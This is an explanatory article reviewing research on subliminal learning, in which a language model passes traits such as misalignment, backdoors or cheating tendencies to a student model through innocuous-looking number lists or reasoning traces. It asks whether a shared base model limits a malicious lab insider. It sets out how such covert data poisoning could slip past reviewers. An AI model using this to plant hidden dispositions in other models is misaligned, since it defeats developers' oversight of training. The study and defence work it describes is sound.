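# Does the shared-base requirement for subliminal trait transmission constrain an AI lab insider?

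## Subliminal transmission and the shared-base condition

Subliminal transmission is the passing of a trait from one language model to another through training data unrelated in meaning to the trait. In the best-known case, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues, from Anthropic, Truthful AI and the University of California, Berkeley, reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They found it when the two models descended from the same base model, but not when the base models differed. The shared-base condition is this requirement for a common base model.

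AI companies train many of their models partly on text that other models wrote, and a person who checks that text may see nothing wrong with it. Someone could therefore try to use such text to give a company's next model a hidden disposition. The shared-base condition seems to rule out most people who might try this, since few of them have a model with the same base as the company's next one. It is much less clear whether the condition also hinders someone who works inside the company.

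### How one model comes to train another

A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model's outputs fit the training data better.

A hypothetical lab building its first assistant starts with random weights and trains the model on an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, here called Base A. The lab then turns Base A into a usable assistant, Assistant 1, by training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding it for good answers of its own (reinforcement learning). All training after pretraining is called post-training. Along the way the lab saves copies of the weights,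 known as checkpoints. The weights a training run starts from are its initialization. For pretraining these are random numbers, and for fine-tuning they are the weights of a base model or a later checkpoint.

Some months later the lab wants a better assistant. Assistant 1 already answers many questions well, so the lab distills it by having it write answers to a large set of prompts and training a fresh copy of Base A on them. Assistant 1 is the teacher, and the new model, Assistant 2, is the student. Both started from Base A, so they meet the shared-base condition, although nobody at the lab set out to meet it. If the lab had instead pretrained a new Base B from random weights and trained it on Assistant 1's answers, the distillation would have looked much the same from outside, but the teacher and student would not have shared a starting point.

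The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a real example of this practice, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning generated by its R1 model, at a reported cost of about $10,000.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "distillation". The technical sense comes from older work in which a small student learned to match a large teacher's probabilities. The colloquial sense covers any training of a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three forms of distillation. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, as Assistant 2 did. In soft-label distillation, it learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In on-policy distillation,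 the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. A lab may well combine such methods. For example, the pipeline in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on a model small enough to run on a user's own device, goes from supervised fine-tuning through on-policy distillation to reinforcement learning.

### The number-sequence experiment

The standard experiment uses hard-label distillation, with data chosen to be as meaningless as possible. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows the original procedure and describes it in four steps.

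The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The prompt tells the model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researchers then ask it to continue a sequence of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that has the wrong format or contains anything besides numbers and separators. The student is another copy of the same model, without the system prompt. The researchers fine-tune it on the remaining prompts and answers, 10,000 pairs in the experiments of Nief and colleagues. They then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, collect 100 answers to each, and count how often it names cats.

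A high count of cat answers alone would prove little, because models tend to favour certain animals before any of this training, and fine-tuning on number lists might shift those preferences for reasons unrelated to the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a control student on numbers that the same model had generated under a neutral system prompt. If the cat student names cats and the control does not, the difference must come from the effect of the teacher's prompt on its numbers.

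In the figures usually quoted from the original experiment, the share of answers that named the owl rose from about 12% before training to over 60% after it.

That shift is large, and not typical of every model. According to Nief and colleagues' description of the original results, transmission was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid interface. In the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix), and not for the owl. OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders cannot easily tell what caused the difference. Nief and colleagues used open-weight models for that reason.

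The test questions can also miss part of the effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests. They recommend measuring both kinds of reply.

Cloud and colleagues found that students also picked up misalignment, a tendency towards harmful or malicious answers, from a misaligned teacher's numbers, computer code and written-out reasoning, according to Askin and colleagues' summary. *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, in Scientific American, reports that the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Brodsky's article for IBM, *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, says that the reasoning traces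 came from mathematics problems and looked correct in content and form; students trained on similar traces from well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned. Numbers gave the strongest effect of the three data types. Later work has extended the range of traits to sycophancy and choice of language, and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) adds a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) and a readiness to cheat at chess.

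Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filters had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not tell better than chance which of them belonged to which trait. Her objection is more plausible for code or reasoning, where a stray word can hint at an attitude, than for lists of three-digit numbers. If the data held a clue that a reader could in principle pick up, a student from any base model ought to be able to learn from it.

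### The original finding on different base models

In the original evidence, students with a different base model from the teacher's did not acquire the teacher's trait. Cloud and colleagues trained two kinds of student on data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher. According to Brodsky's account of the study, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano acquired the trait, but a model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did not.

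Dubiński and colleagues later obtained the same result with a skill in place of a preference. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in strings of words, had it answer unrelated everyday instructions, and filtered out anything to do with counting or spelling. A student from the same base, trained on these answers, improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. Its control, trained on the untuned model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%. A student from a different base, Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the untrained model, so the skill did not transfer. Nemotron is able to learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%. The experiment covers only one trait and one pair of models, and three of the paper's four authors also worked on the original study, so it is not a fully independent check.

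The shared-base condition is that teacher and student start from the same weights. Press accounts, including Brodsky's, often say "architecture" instead, but an architecture is the number and arrangement of a network's layers, and two models can share one while having entirely different weights. Cloud describes models derived from the same base model, and Blank and colleagues describe a shared initialization. Both expressions refer to weights. Brodsky's article supports this reading, since it reports that closely related models trained from different checkpoints did not always transmit traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical argument for why a common starting point should matter. However, "requirement" may be too strong a word, because Feng and colleagues and others have since observed weak transfer between different bases.

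Cloud told Brodsky that, given the original result, developers need to worry about transmission in "only a limited number of settings", because it needs a common base.

The conclusion follows from the experiment only if developers seldom train a student on the outputs of a teacher from the same base. This is plausible for much of the field. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes distilling closed commercial models into smaller open ones as common practice, and those two models will usually come from different companies and pretraining runs. But the premise is false in the imagined lab, because Assistant 1 and Assistant 2 both come from Base A. Same-base distillation can be rare worldwide and still be normal inside a company that builds its own models.

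### Outsiders and insiders

Here, an insider is a person with legitimate access to a lab's models, data or training systems who misuses it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a broader definition that covers anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, and it includes harm through negligence and accident. A careless engineer could pass on a trait by distilling from a model that nobody knew was misaligned. But that engineer isn't trying to transmit a trait, so the question of whether the shared-base condition constrains an insider concerns malicious insiders. These can include contractors and vendors with access, as well as employees who work with an outside party, which CISA calls a collusive threat.

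Security specialists worry about insiders because they already have access. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, notes that an insider can poison training data or steal weights without the elaborate intrusion an external attacker would need. Most of the cases it lists are thefts of trade secrets. In the only sabotage case, an intern allegedly disrupted model training by tampering with code, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a Chinese news source cited by Reuters. None of these cases involved subliminal transmission.

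In the running example, an outsider who wants to influence Assistant 2 has to get data into its training set, and under the shared-base condition that data has to come from a model derived from Base A. If the lab keeps Base A's weights private, the outsider cannot build a teacher from them, and number lists from another company's model should have no effect. But some labs publish their weights, and an outsider can sometimes build a teacher without access to them. Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to make a teacher and a student from the same base. The students they trained were their own copies, however, and did not affect OpenAI's next release.

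Most of this doesn't apply to an insider. Base A, its checkpoints and Assistant 1 are all on the lab's systems, and if the lab already distils Assistant 1 into Assistant 2, the ordinary pipeline satisfies the condition without the insider doing anything. The insider still has to do the other parts of the task, such as obtaining a teacher with the trait and getting its outputs into the training run. If the lab instead pretrains a new base model for every generation, an insider who can only use the old models is in much the same position as the outsider.

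*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies that must report such risks to regulators, sorts safety arguments by whether they concern a person's means, motive or opportunity to cause harm undetected. A safety argument based on the shared-base condition concerns means and opportunity. According to the guide, arguments that a person lacks the means are the most likely to weaken over time, and arguments that a person lacks the opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests them against simulated attackers. A lab that relied on the condition would therefore need evidence about its own pipelines, which experiments with owl preferences and small Qwen models cannot provide.

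### Three separate questions

Whether the shared-base condition constrains an insider is really three questions, and each calls for different evidence.

A shared base may be necessary for any transmission at all, or only for strong transmission. Experiments with teachers and students from different bases can test this. Feng and colleagues, reviewing the work up to late 2026, conclude that the effect is strongest with a shared base and that there is decent evidence of some transfer without one, at least in closely related phenomena.

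Whether lab pipelines meet the shared-base condition depends on how often a company pretrains from scratch, which model writes the training data for which other model, and which weights each training run starts from. Experiments on models' animal preferences don't address this. The evidence is patchy because the public knows little about how companies develop their most advanced models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

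The shared-base requirement constrains an insider only if removing it would change what the insider could achieve. A shared base does not guarantee transmission. Blank and colleagues found that Qwen students did not pick up a liking for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, even though teacher and student were the same model. An insider with a perfectly matched teacher might still fail because of the trait, the training method or a colleague's review of the data, and those factors would then be protecting the lab. The requirement may also be irrelevant to an employee with permission to edit training data or change a reward, who may have more direct ways to alter a model and so not need a teacher. For the requirement to stop an insider, it has to be strict, the lab's pipeline has to fail to meet it, and the insider must have no way to arrange a match and no easier route to the same end.

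## Why a common starting point matters

A student model imitates its teacher by changing its weights, and many different weight changes can produce the same change in outputs. When both models start from the same weights, the changes that help the student match the teacher's outputs tend to resemble those that gave the teacher its trait. Otherwise, the student may match the outputs through different changes. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, which differ on how strict the shared-base condition should be.

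### The first-order argument

Cloud and colleagues backed their experiments with a theorem about a single small training step. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of it for squared loss. The argument is first-order, meaning it treats every change as small enough for its effects to be proportional to its size.

The base model has a list of weights, w. The teacher's weights are w + D, where D is a small change, and the student's weights start at w. Both models receive the same inputs, which can be random noise or requests for number lists, and the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

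The Jacobian, J, is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the base's by about JD, and this is the gap that the student has to close. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much that weight can help to close it. With a step size of η, the student's change S is

S = η J′JD

where J′ is J with its rows and columns exchanged.

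The inner product of S and D shows whether the two changes point in broadly the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the corresponding entries of the two lists and add up the results:

D · S = η |JD|²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if JD is zero, meaning the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for these inputs. Otherwise, the student's first step has a component in the direction of the teacher's change.

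The calculation doesn't depend on what the data is about, because the inputs enter it only through J. The argument therefore still holds if a filter removes every mention of cats, provided that the teacher's change still affects the remaining outputs.

The derivation assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's numerical outputs, as in soft-label distillation. In hard-label distillation, each token is a noisy indication of the teacher's probabilities, so the result holds on average over many tokens but not for each one.

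### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its output on the training data is the product ab, and its trait is a. The base model has a = 1 and b = 1, so its output is 1. The teacher has a = 1.2 and b = 1, so its output and trait are both 1.2.

A student that starts from the base has an output 0.2 below the teacher's. Raising either weight raises the output at a rate of 1, so a training step of size 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 to each weight and moves the student to (1.1, 1.1). Its trait has risen towards the teacher's, although the training data contained only products.

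A second student starts at (−1, −1). Its output is also 1, so you can't tell it from the first student by output alone. But to raise the product, it has to make both weights more negative. The same training step takes it to (−1.1, −1.1), and its trait falls.

Both students now output 1.21, close to the teacher's 1.2. They imitate the teacher equally well on the data, but their traits have moved in opposite directions.

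If someone swaps two units in a hidden layer of a large network, together with their connections, the order of the weights changes but the network computes exactly the same outputs. There is no particular reason to expect two pretraining runs that start from different random weights to arrange their units in the same order.

### What the argument does not prove

The two-weight model also shows a limit of the guarantee. If the first student continues to train, it settles at about (1.095, 1.095), where the product is 1.2. The data determine only the product, so the student's trait stops slightly less than halfway to the teacher's.

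A positive inner product does not guarantee a stronger trait either. Suppose the teacher is (1.1, 0.8). Its trait has risen from 1 to 1.1, but its output has fallen to 0.88. A student at (1, 1) lowers its output to match by moving to (0.94, 0.94). The inner product of the two changes is positive, as the argument requires, because the student has followed the teacher's fall in b, but the student's trait has fallen from 1 to 0.94. The student's trait is sure to strengthen only when D points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, as it does if one small training step on the trait produced the teacher.

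The argument can fail when changes are large. A teacher at (−2, −1) has a trait of −2 and an output of 2. The student at (1, 1) raises its output by moving to (1.5, 1.5), away from the teacher.

Finally, the argument does not rule out transmission without a shared base. A student that starts at (0.8, 1.25) also outputs 1, and one step on the original teacher's output raises its trait from 0.8 to 0.925. In general, a student whose initial outputs equal the base's but whose Jacobian K is different changes by ηK′JD. The inner product of this change with D is η(KD) · (JD), which can be positive, negative or zero. With a shared base, K equals J and (KD) · (JD) is a square, so it cannot be negative.

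Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment lasts over many steps. They used small networks that classify MNIST images, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that its training ignored. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never trained on a digit, yet it classified an average of 55% of the test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

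At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would most improve its digit recognition. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. When they removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The slight alignment therefore caused the transmission in this network. They caution that the result may not carry over to settings where higher-order effects dominate.

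Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, suggest why such weak agreement could add up. They divide the student's progress on the teacher's task into three parts. The first always helps, for the same reason that |JD|² cannot be negative. The second comes from the drift of the Jacobian as the weights change, and the third from the teacher's training on other examples. In their account, the second and third behave like noise and cancel out over many steps, while the first accumulates. Their measurements fit this account, but they assume the cancellation rather than prove it.

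In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, students named cats in 91% of their answers after training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, but in only 34% after training on its answers to medical questions. So the choice of inputs can matter a great deal even when teacher and student share a base.

### The steering-vector account

The gradient argument applies to almost any network and any trait, so it gives little detail about what a language model picks up from a list of numbers. Blank and colleagues propose that the model mainly picks up a steering vector. This is a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes text.

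The teacher's vector is the average difference between the original model's activations under the cat-loving system prompt and under the neutral one, recorded on number prompts at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The student's vector is the corresponding difference between the fine-tuned student and the original model, both given the neutral prompt. During training, the student's vector became steadily more aligned with the teacher's, while the control student's cosine similarity to the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1.

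To test whether the vector causes anything, which alignment alone does not show, the researchers intervened on both models. In the teacher, they first kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the activations while the model wrote its numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference, so the vector is largely necessary. They then dropped the cat prompt and added the vector instead. Students trained on the resulting numbers named cats far more often than the original model did, so the vector is also largely sufficient.

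Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it express the trait much more often. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait behaviour. In another experiment, where the teacher was fine-tuned instead of prompted, the student's vector reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it eliminated over 80%.

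Blank and colleagues acknowledge that these figures leave part of the effect unexplained. They also chose the layers and intervention strength separately for different tests. In Qwen, for example, they took the teacher's vector from layer 23 to test sufficiency and from layer 20 to test necessity. The evidence is therefore clearer for one dominant direction than for a single fixed vector that explains the whole effect.

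The account explains why some traits fail to transmit between identical models. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire a preference for those whose vectors could change the original model's stated preference (a correlation of 0.75). Students trained on the outputs of a model steered with a random vector still learned that vector, but they acquired no recognisable trait because the vector had no meaning.

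It also suggests why the base model matters. A vector for loving cats makes a model talk about cats, but also shifts which numbers it chooses, in ways that depend on that model's weights. Filtering removes the talk of cats and leaves the shifts in the numbers. A student can learn the vector from those numbers only if the same vector would shift its own choices in a similar way.

Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a steered model predicts text. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, open models from unrelated families, and extracted vectors from each for four animals and six emotions. If a vector leaves traces in the numbers a model generates, steering the model with that vector should make those numbers easier for it to predict. This happened most reliably when the numbers and the vector came from the same model. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it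 worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

A repeat of the test used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which share a base but differ in post-training. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. This time steering improved prediction in every combination. On text that openly expressed the trait, steering Instruct reduced its prediction loss by 61.3% for its own text and by 57.3% for Think's. On number lists, the gains across variants were smaller but still positive. The vectors thus seem to keep much of their model-specific effect through different post-training, which matters for a lab whose assistants are all built on one base. However, better prediction does not establish that an Instruct student would acquire a trait from Think's numbers.

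A single vector seems too simple to explain some traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained student models that picked up a letter-counting skill, and also optimised a vector directly to reproduce that skill. For counts from 0 to 10, the vector did better than one type of student and worse than another. For counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's training had not included, the better type of student scored 11.1%, the untrained model 0.1% and the vector 0%. The student's accuracy was low, but it shows that the student had learned something the vector could not supply.

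The steering-vector account also doesn't extend to the digit networks. Blank and colleagues let an MNIST student adjust only the constants added to its units, the nearest equivalent of learning a steering vector, and its accuracy stayed close to 10%. The account is best read as explaining how language models acquire simple preferences, mostly in students trained with LoRA. Researchers dispute how much LoRA and the choice of optimizer matter.

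### Divergence tokens

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (ICLR 2026), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the places in the data that carry the trait. Suppose a cat-loving teacher writes a list of numbers. At most positions, a teacher that loved some other animal would choose the same token if given the same preceding text. The tokens at the few positions where it would choose differently are called divergence tokens, and they make up roughly 5% to 18% of the total.

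The researchers then trained students on the same data but computed the loss at only some of the token positions. Students that learned only from the divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while those that learned only from the remaining tokens acquired little or none of it. The researchers used the other teachers' outputs only to identify the divergence tokens, not as training data.

This agrees with the gradient argument, in which a student learns about the teacher's change only where that change affects the outputs. It also casts doubt on an earlier theory that particular numbers are tied to particular animals in the model's vocabulary. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues still found transmission when they trained only on tokens without such ties.

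Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they do not explain why a student needs a particular base to learn the trait from it. A student from another base can train on exactly the same tokens, and whether it acquires the trait depends on its own weights. Explaining that dependence requires one of the other accounts.

### Matching output heads

Brockers and colleagues dispute that the whole network has to start from the same weights. They split the final layer of an MNIST network into a class head, which identifies the digit, and an auxiliary head, which produces the spare outputs the student trains on. They then gave different parts of the student new random weights before training it.

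With new weights in both hidden layers, transmission was less efficient but still occurred if the network had enough spare outputs. It was much weaker with a new auxiliary head, and with a new class head the student never did better than chance. Transmission even survived when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network, a different architecture designed for images. The student needed a similar capacity to the teacher's, because one that was too narrow could not reproduce the teacher's outputs and one that was too wide overfitted the noise.

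The two-weight example helps show why this works. If b is the output head and is fixed at 1 in both models, a student can match the teacher's output only by bringing a to 1.2, whatever value a starts at. From a = −1, steps of size 0.5 take a to 0.1, 0.65 and 0.925, and it continues towards 1.2. The mirror-image student moved the wrong way because its b had the opposite sign.

A partial mismatch between the student's and teacher's auxiliary heads weakens the effect gradually. Brockers and colleagues calculate that a small disturbance of the auxiliary head reduces the average cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's changes by at least a factor of √(1 + r²), where r is the size of the disturbance relative to the head. They also found that transmission can fail even when the student and teacher share their entire starting point. As they widened the last hidden layer, the student's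 accuracy first rose and then collapsed, although the teacher remained accurate. The collapse happened mainly because training noise had moved the student's auxiliary head away from the teacher's.

A language model uses a single vocabulary layer to turn its final activations into probabilities for every token, including numbers and animal names. Brockers and colleagues expect the number tokens to act like the auxiliary head and the trait's tokens like the class head. If they are right, models from one family with similar vocabulary layers might transmit traits to each other even if their hidden layers differ. They have not tested this, and there is some evidence against it. Blank and colleagues found no measurable transfer from Qwen2.5-7B to other sizes of Qwen2.5.

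### Alignment in the trait's own subspace

Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, argue that transmission depends on how similarly two models represent the trait itself. They trained a very small language model, the teacher, on artificial sentences with two labels. The public label recorded whether two words matched, and the private label recorded an unrelated yes-or-no feature, the hidden trait. Student models then learned to reproduce only the teacher's public answers. To measure leakage, they trained a simple classifier to read the private label from each student's internal representation, and reported its accuracy minus the 50% expected from guessing.

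Leakage was 0.24 for a same-base student and 0.12 and 0.13 for two students with fresh random weights. All three students' representations were similar to the teacher's overall, scoring at least 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. They differed more along the one direction that best separated the private label in the teacher, where the same-base student scored 0.63 and the others scored 0.24 and 0.21.

These results are hard to interpret because the same-base student began as a copy of the trained teacher. Unlike the students in the number experiments, it already had the trait in its weights before distillation started, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.12 may reflect what it retained rather than what it learned.

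Another of the paper's results conflicts with its account. A student with fresh weights, trained on a different dataset, reached a leakage of 0.20 even though its alignment with the trait direction was only 0.25. The researchers also penalised alignment while training the same-base student. Leakage fell from 0.236 to 0.212, which is within the margin of error of the original figure.

### Strict and graded predictions

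The accounts differ on whether transmission should stop as soon as the bases differ, or should weaken as the relevant parts of the two models become less alike.

| Account | What teacher and student must share | Prediction for different bases |
|---|---|---|
| First-order argument | Starting weights | None, since the guarantee no longer applies |
| Noise-cancelling version (Li and colleagues) | Starting weights | Strict: no transmission |
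| Steering vectors (Blank and colleagues) | The vector's side effects on unrelated text | Nearly strict between families, graded among close relatives |
| Divergence tokens (Schrodi and colleagues) | Not specified | None |
| Output heads (Brockers and colleagues) | Output layers | Graded, and possible with different hidden layers |
| Subspace alignment (Okatan and colleagues) | The direction that represents the trait | Graded |

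Li and colleagues call a shared initialization a "strict prerequisite". Their MNIST student reached 75.2% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% with different ones, close to the 8.4% of a student with no distillation. Their algebra shows that a shared start helps, but their claim that it is necessary rests on this experiment. Brockers and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the same kind of task, and the output heads may explain the disagreement. A new initialization normally replaces the heads too, and in Brockers and colleagues' tests a new class head was enough to keep the student at chance.

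*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between small Pythia models with different starting weights, which is also hard to reconcile with a strict requirement that language models share a starting point.

The first-order argument still applies, by degree, when the two starting points are close but not identical. Suppose the student starts at w + E, where E is another small change, such as a little extra training. Its first step is then ηJ′J(D − E), and the inner product of that step with D is η(|JD|² − JD · JE). This stays positive as long as E affects the outputs on the training data less than D does. If the hypothetical lab started Assistant 2 from a checkpoint slightly later than Base A, that difference alone would probably not prevent transmission from Assistant 1.

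## How strict the condition is

In the original comparison, the student that did not acquire the trait had a base model from a different company. Base models from two companies differ in almost every way, including their initial random weights, the training text and its order, the number of weights and the architecture, so when a trait fails to pass between them, nobody can tell which difference stopped it. Researchers have since varied these properties separately, and some transmission remained after each change, so a shared base is not strictly necessary. It still helps a lot in hard-label distillation, but the advantage seems to disappear in soft-label distillation, at least in small models.

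### Changing one property at a time

Angela Tang, Vishesh Anand and Gonçalo Paulo ran the most thorough test, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models whose developers had pretrained several versions with deliberate differences. Most were versions of Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, less than a fortieth as many as the Qwen model in the standard number experiment. Some versions started from the same random weights but received the training text in a different order. Others started from different random weights and received the text in the same order, or differed in both respects. With OLMo-1B, the researchers could also vary the text itself, because versions of it had been pretrained on three different collections.

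In these comparisons, "initialization" means the random weights that pretraining started from. Two Pythia models that started from the same weights but were trained on their text in a different order end up with different weights, so they are different base models. A teacher built on one and a student built on the other do not meet the shared-base condition.

Several published Pythia versions had the same random starting weights despite being labeled as having different ones, so the researchers pretrained two replacements and a fresh copy of the original for comparison.

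Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the researchers adapted the number experiment. They used fine-tuning, not a system prompt, to make the teacher prefer an animal. They then gave the student 50 openings such as "My favorite animal species is the" and averaged the probability it assigned to the animal's name as the next word. A control student trained with the same settings on numbers from the base model the teacher was fine-tuned from. The gain is the student's probability minus the control's, in percentage points.

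### Counting the runs that beat every control

If only a few combinations of settings transmit the preference, the average gain may be close to zero even though transmission is real. Tang, Anand and Paulo therefore counted what they call exceedances, which are runs where the student gives the animal a higher probability than every control student does for the same animal and the same two base models.

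In the tests of whether a dog preference passes between Pythia models with different random weights and data order, each pair of base models had ten teachers and 56 combinations of student settings, which gives 560 students and 56 controls. The standard is demanding because a student counts only if it beats all 56 controls, including those trained with quite different settings.

Some students will still pass by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers took each group of runs with the same base models and student settings, randomly chose which run to treat as the control, and counted the exceedances again. They repeated this shuffle 20,000 times. For Pythia models that differed in both random weights and data order, 95% of shuffles gave 586 exceedances or fewer, while the real count was 5,010 out of 26,879 runs. In all ten conditions they compared, the real count was higher than in any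 shuffle.

The table shows how often students beat every control, followed by the median and largest gains among those students only.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
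| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialization, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Different initialization and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
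| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, either way | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, either way | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

These results rule out a strict requirement, at least for small base models and simple preferences. Preferences passed in both directions between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which cannot share starting weights because their layers differ in number and width. This contradicts the strict prediction that Li and colleagues based on digit networks. The output-head account doesn't obviously explain the result either, since pretraining runs that start from different random weights have different initial output layers as well as hidden layers.

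The median gains include only runs that beat the controls. Among Pythia models with different initialization and data order, only 19% of runs did so, and their median gain was 0.8 points. The median over all runs would almost certainly be lower. In the same-model condition, nearly every run beat the controls, so the median of 35.3 points is close to the typical result. The real gap between the two conditions is therefore wider than the difference between these medians.

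A small gain is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The untuned Pythia-160M models assigned the tested animals probabilities of roughly 0.1% to 1.2%. A rise of 0.8 percentage points could double such a probability, but the model would still name something else almost every time.

The pooled figures also combine animals with quite different results. Between Pythia models that differed in both initialization and data order, the median gain among exceedances was 5.6 points for dogs, but less than 1 point for cats, lions and pigs. The largest gain, 61.1 points, also came from a dog run. For lions, transmission between models that shared only their data order was not statistically significant.

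This mixture largely explains why, in the table, Pythia models that share only their data order have a higher median gain than models that share neither property. Dogs make up about half of the exceedances in the shared-order condition but only a fifth when models share neither property. When the researchers compared matched sets of runs, a shared data order did not raise the average gain.

### How much a shared base is worth

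To compare the conditions fairly, Tang, Anand and Paulo also averaged the gains over matched sets of runs, whether or not the students had beaten the controls. For the dog preference, Pythia students with the teacher's own base gained 45 points more than students whose base started from different random weights and was trained on the text in a different order. They gained 38 points more than students whose base differed only in the order of the text. Sharing only the random weights therefore added about 7 points compared with sharing neither.

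In OLMo, students with the teacher's own base gained 8 to 9 points more than students with any other base. Sharing the initial random weights made no detectable difference. The finished base model therefore seems to matter far more than its initial weights. This is consistent with the shared-base condition if the condition is read as a claim about how strong transmission is.

The advantage also held when the researchers used the same teachers and number lists and changed only the student's base. The student with the teacher's base had the stronger preference at every point measured during training in 70 of 72 comparisons among Pythia models and in all 15 among OLMo models. In the two exceptions, the same-base student led at first, but its preference peaked and then declined while the other student's kept rising.

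Both exceptions involved teachers built on the same retrained Pythia model. This model passed the dog preference strongly to two other models pretrained with nominally the same settings, but acquired little from either. Such imbalances were common. Among the OLMo models, the version trained on the C4 dataset was a comparatively strong teacher for the other two, and the version trained on Dolma was a comparatively good student of both.

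Similarity between two models cannot explain this asymmetry, because model A is as similar to model B as B is to A. The researchers suggest that transmitting a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities, since checkpoints from the same pretraining run can be good at one and poor at the other. Anyone testing whether a trait can pass between two base models would have to test both directions.

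The Pythia gains may not carry over to an ordinary training pipeline. The students trained for up to 20 passes over the same number lists, and the strongest transmission between different models often appeared late, when the student had also become worse at predicting ordinary text. A lab would have little reason to train a model for so long on such narrow data, and would probably notice the damage. However, general damage does not explain the effect, because the control students deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference. Transmission was also detectable after much shorter training, and the OLMo students showed it with hardly any loss of language ability.

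Small models may also learn from a cruder signal than large ones do. In Pythia, the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, without their order or context, accounted for 40% to 92% of the same-model gain. When earlier researchers shuffled the numbers in larger chat models, most of the effect vanished. An unrelated model might learn more easily from a simple preference for certain numbers than from a pattern that depends on context. If so, the Pythia results would exaggerate what happens in larger models. OLMo gives some evidence against this explanation. Number frequencies alone accounted for only 5% to 36% of its same-model gain, yet more than a third of its runs between different models beat every control.

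### Larger models from different companies

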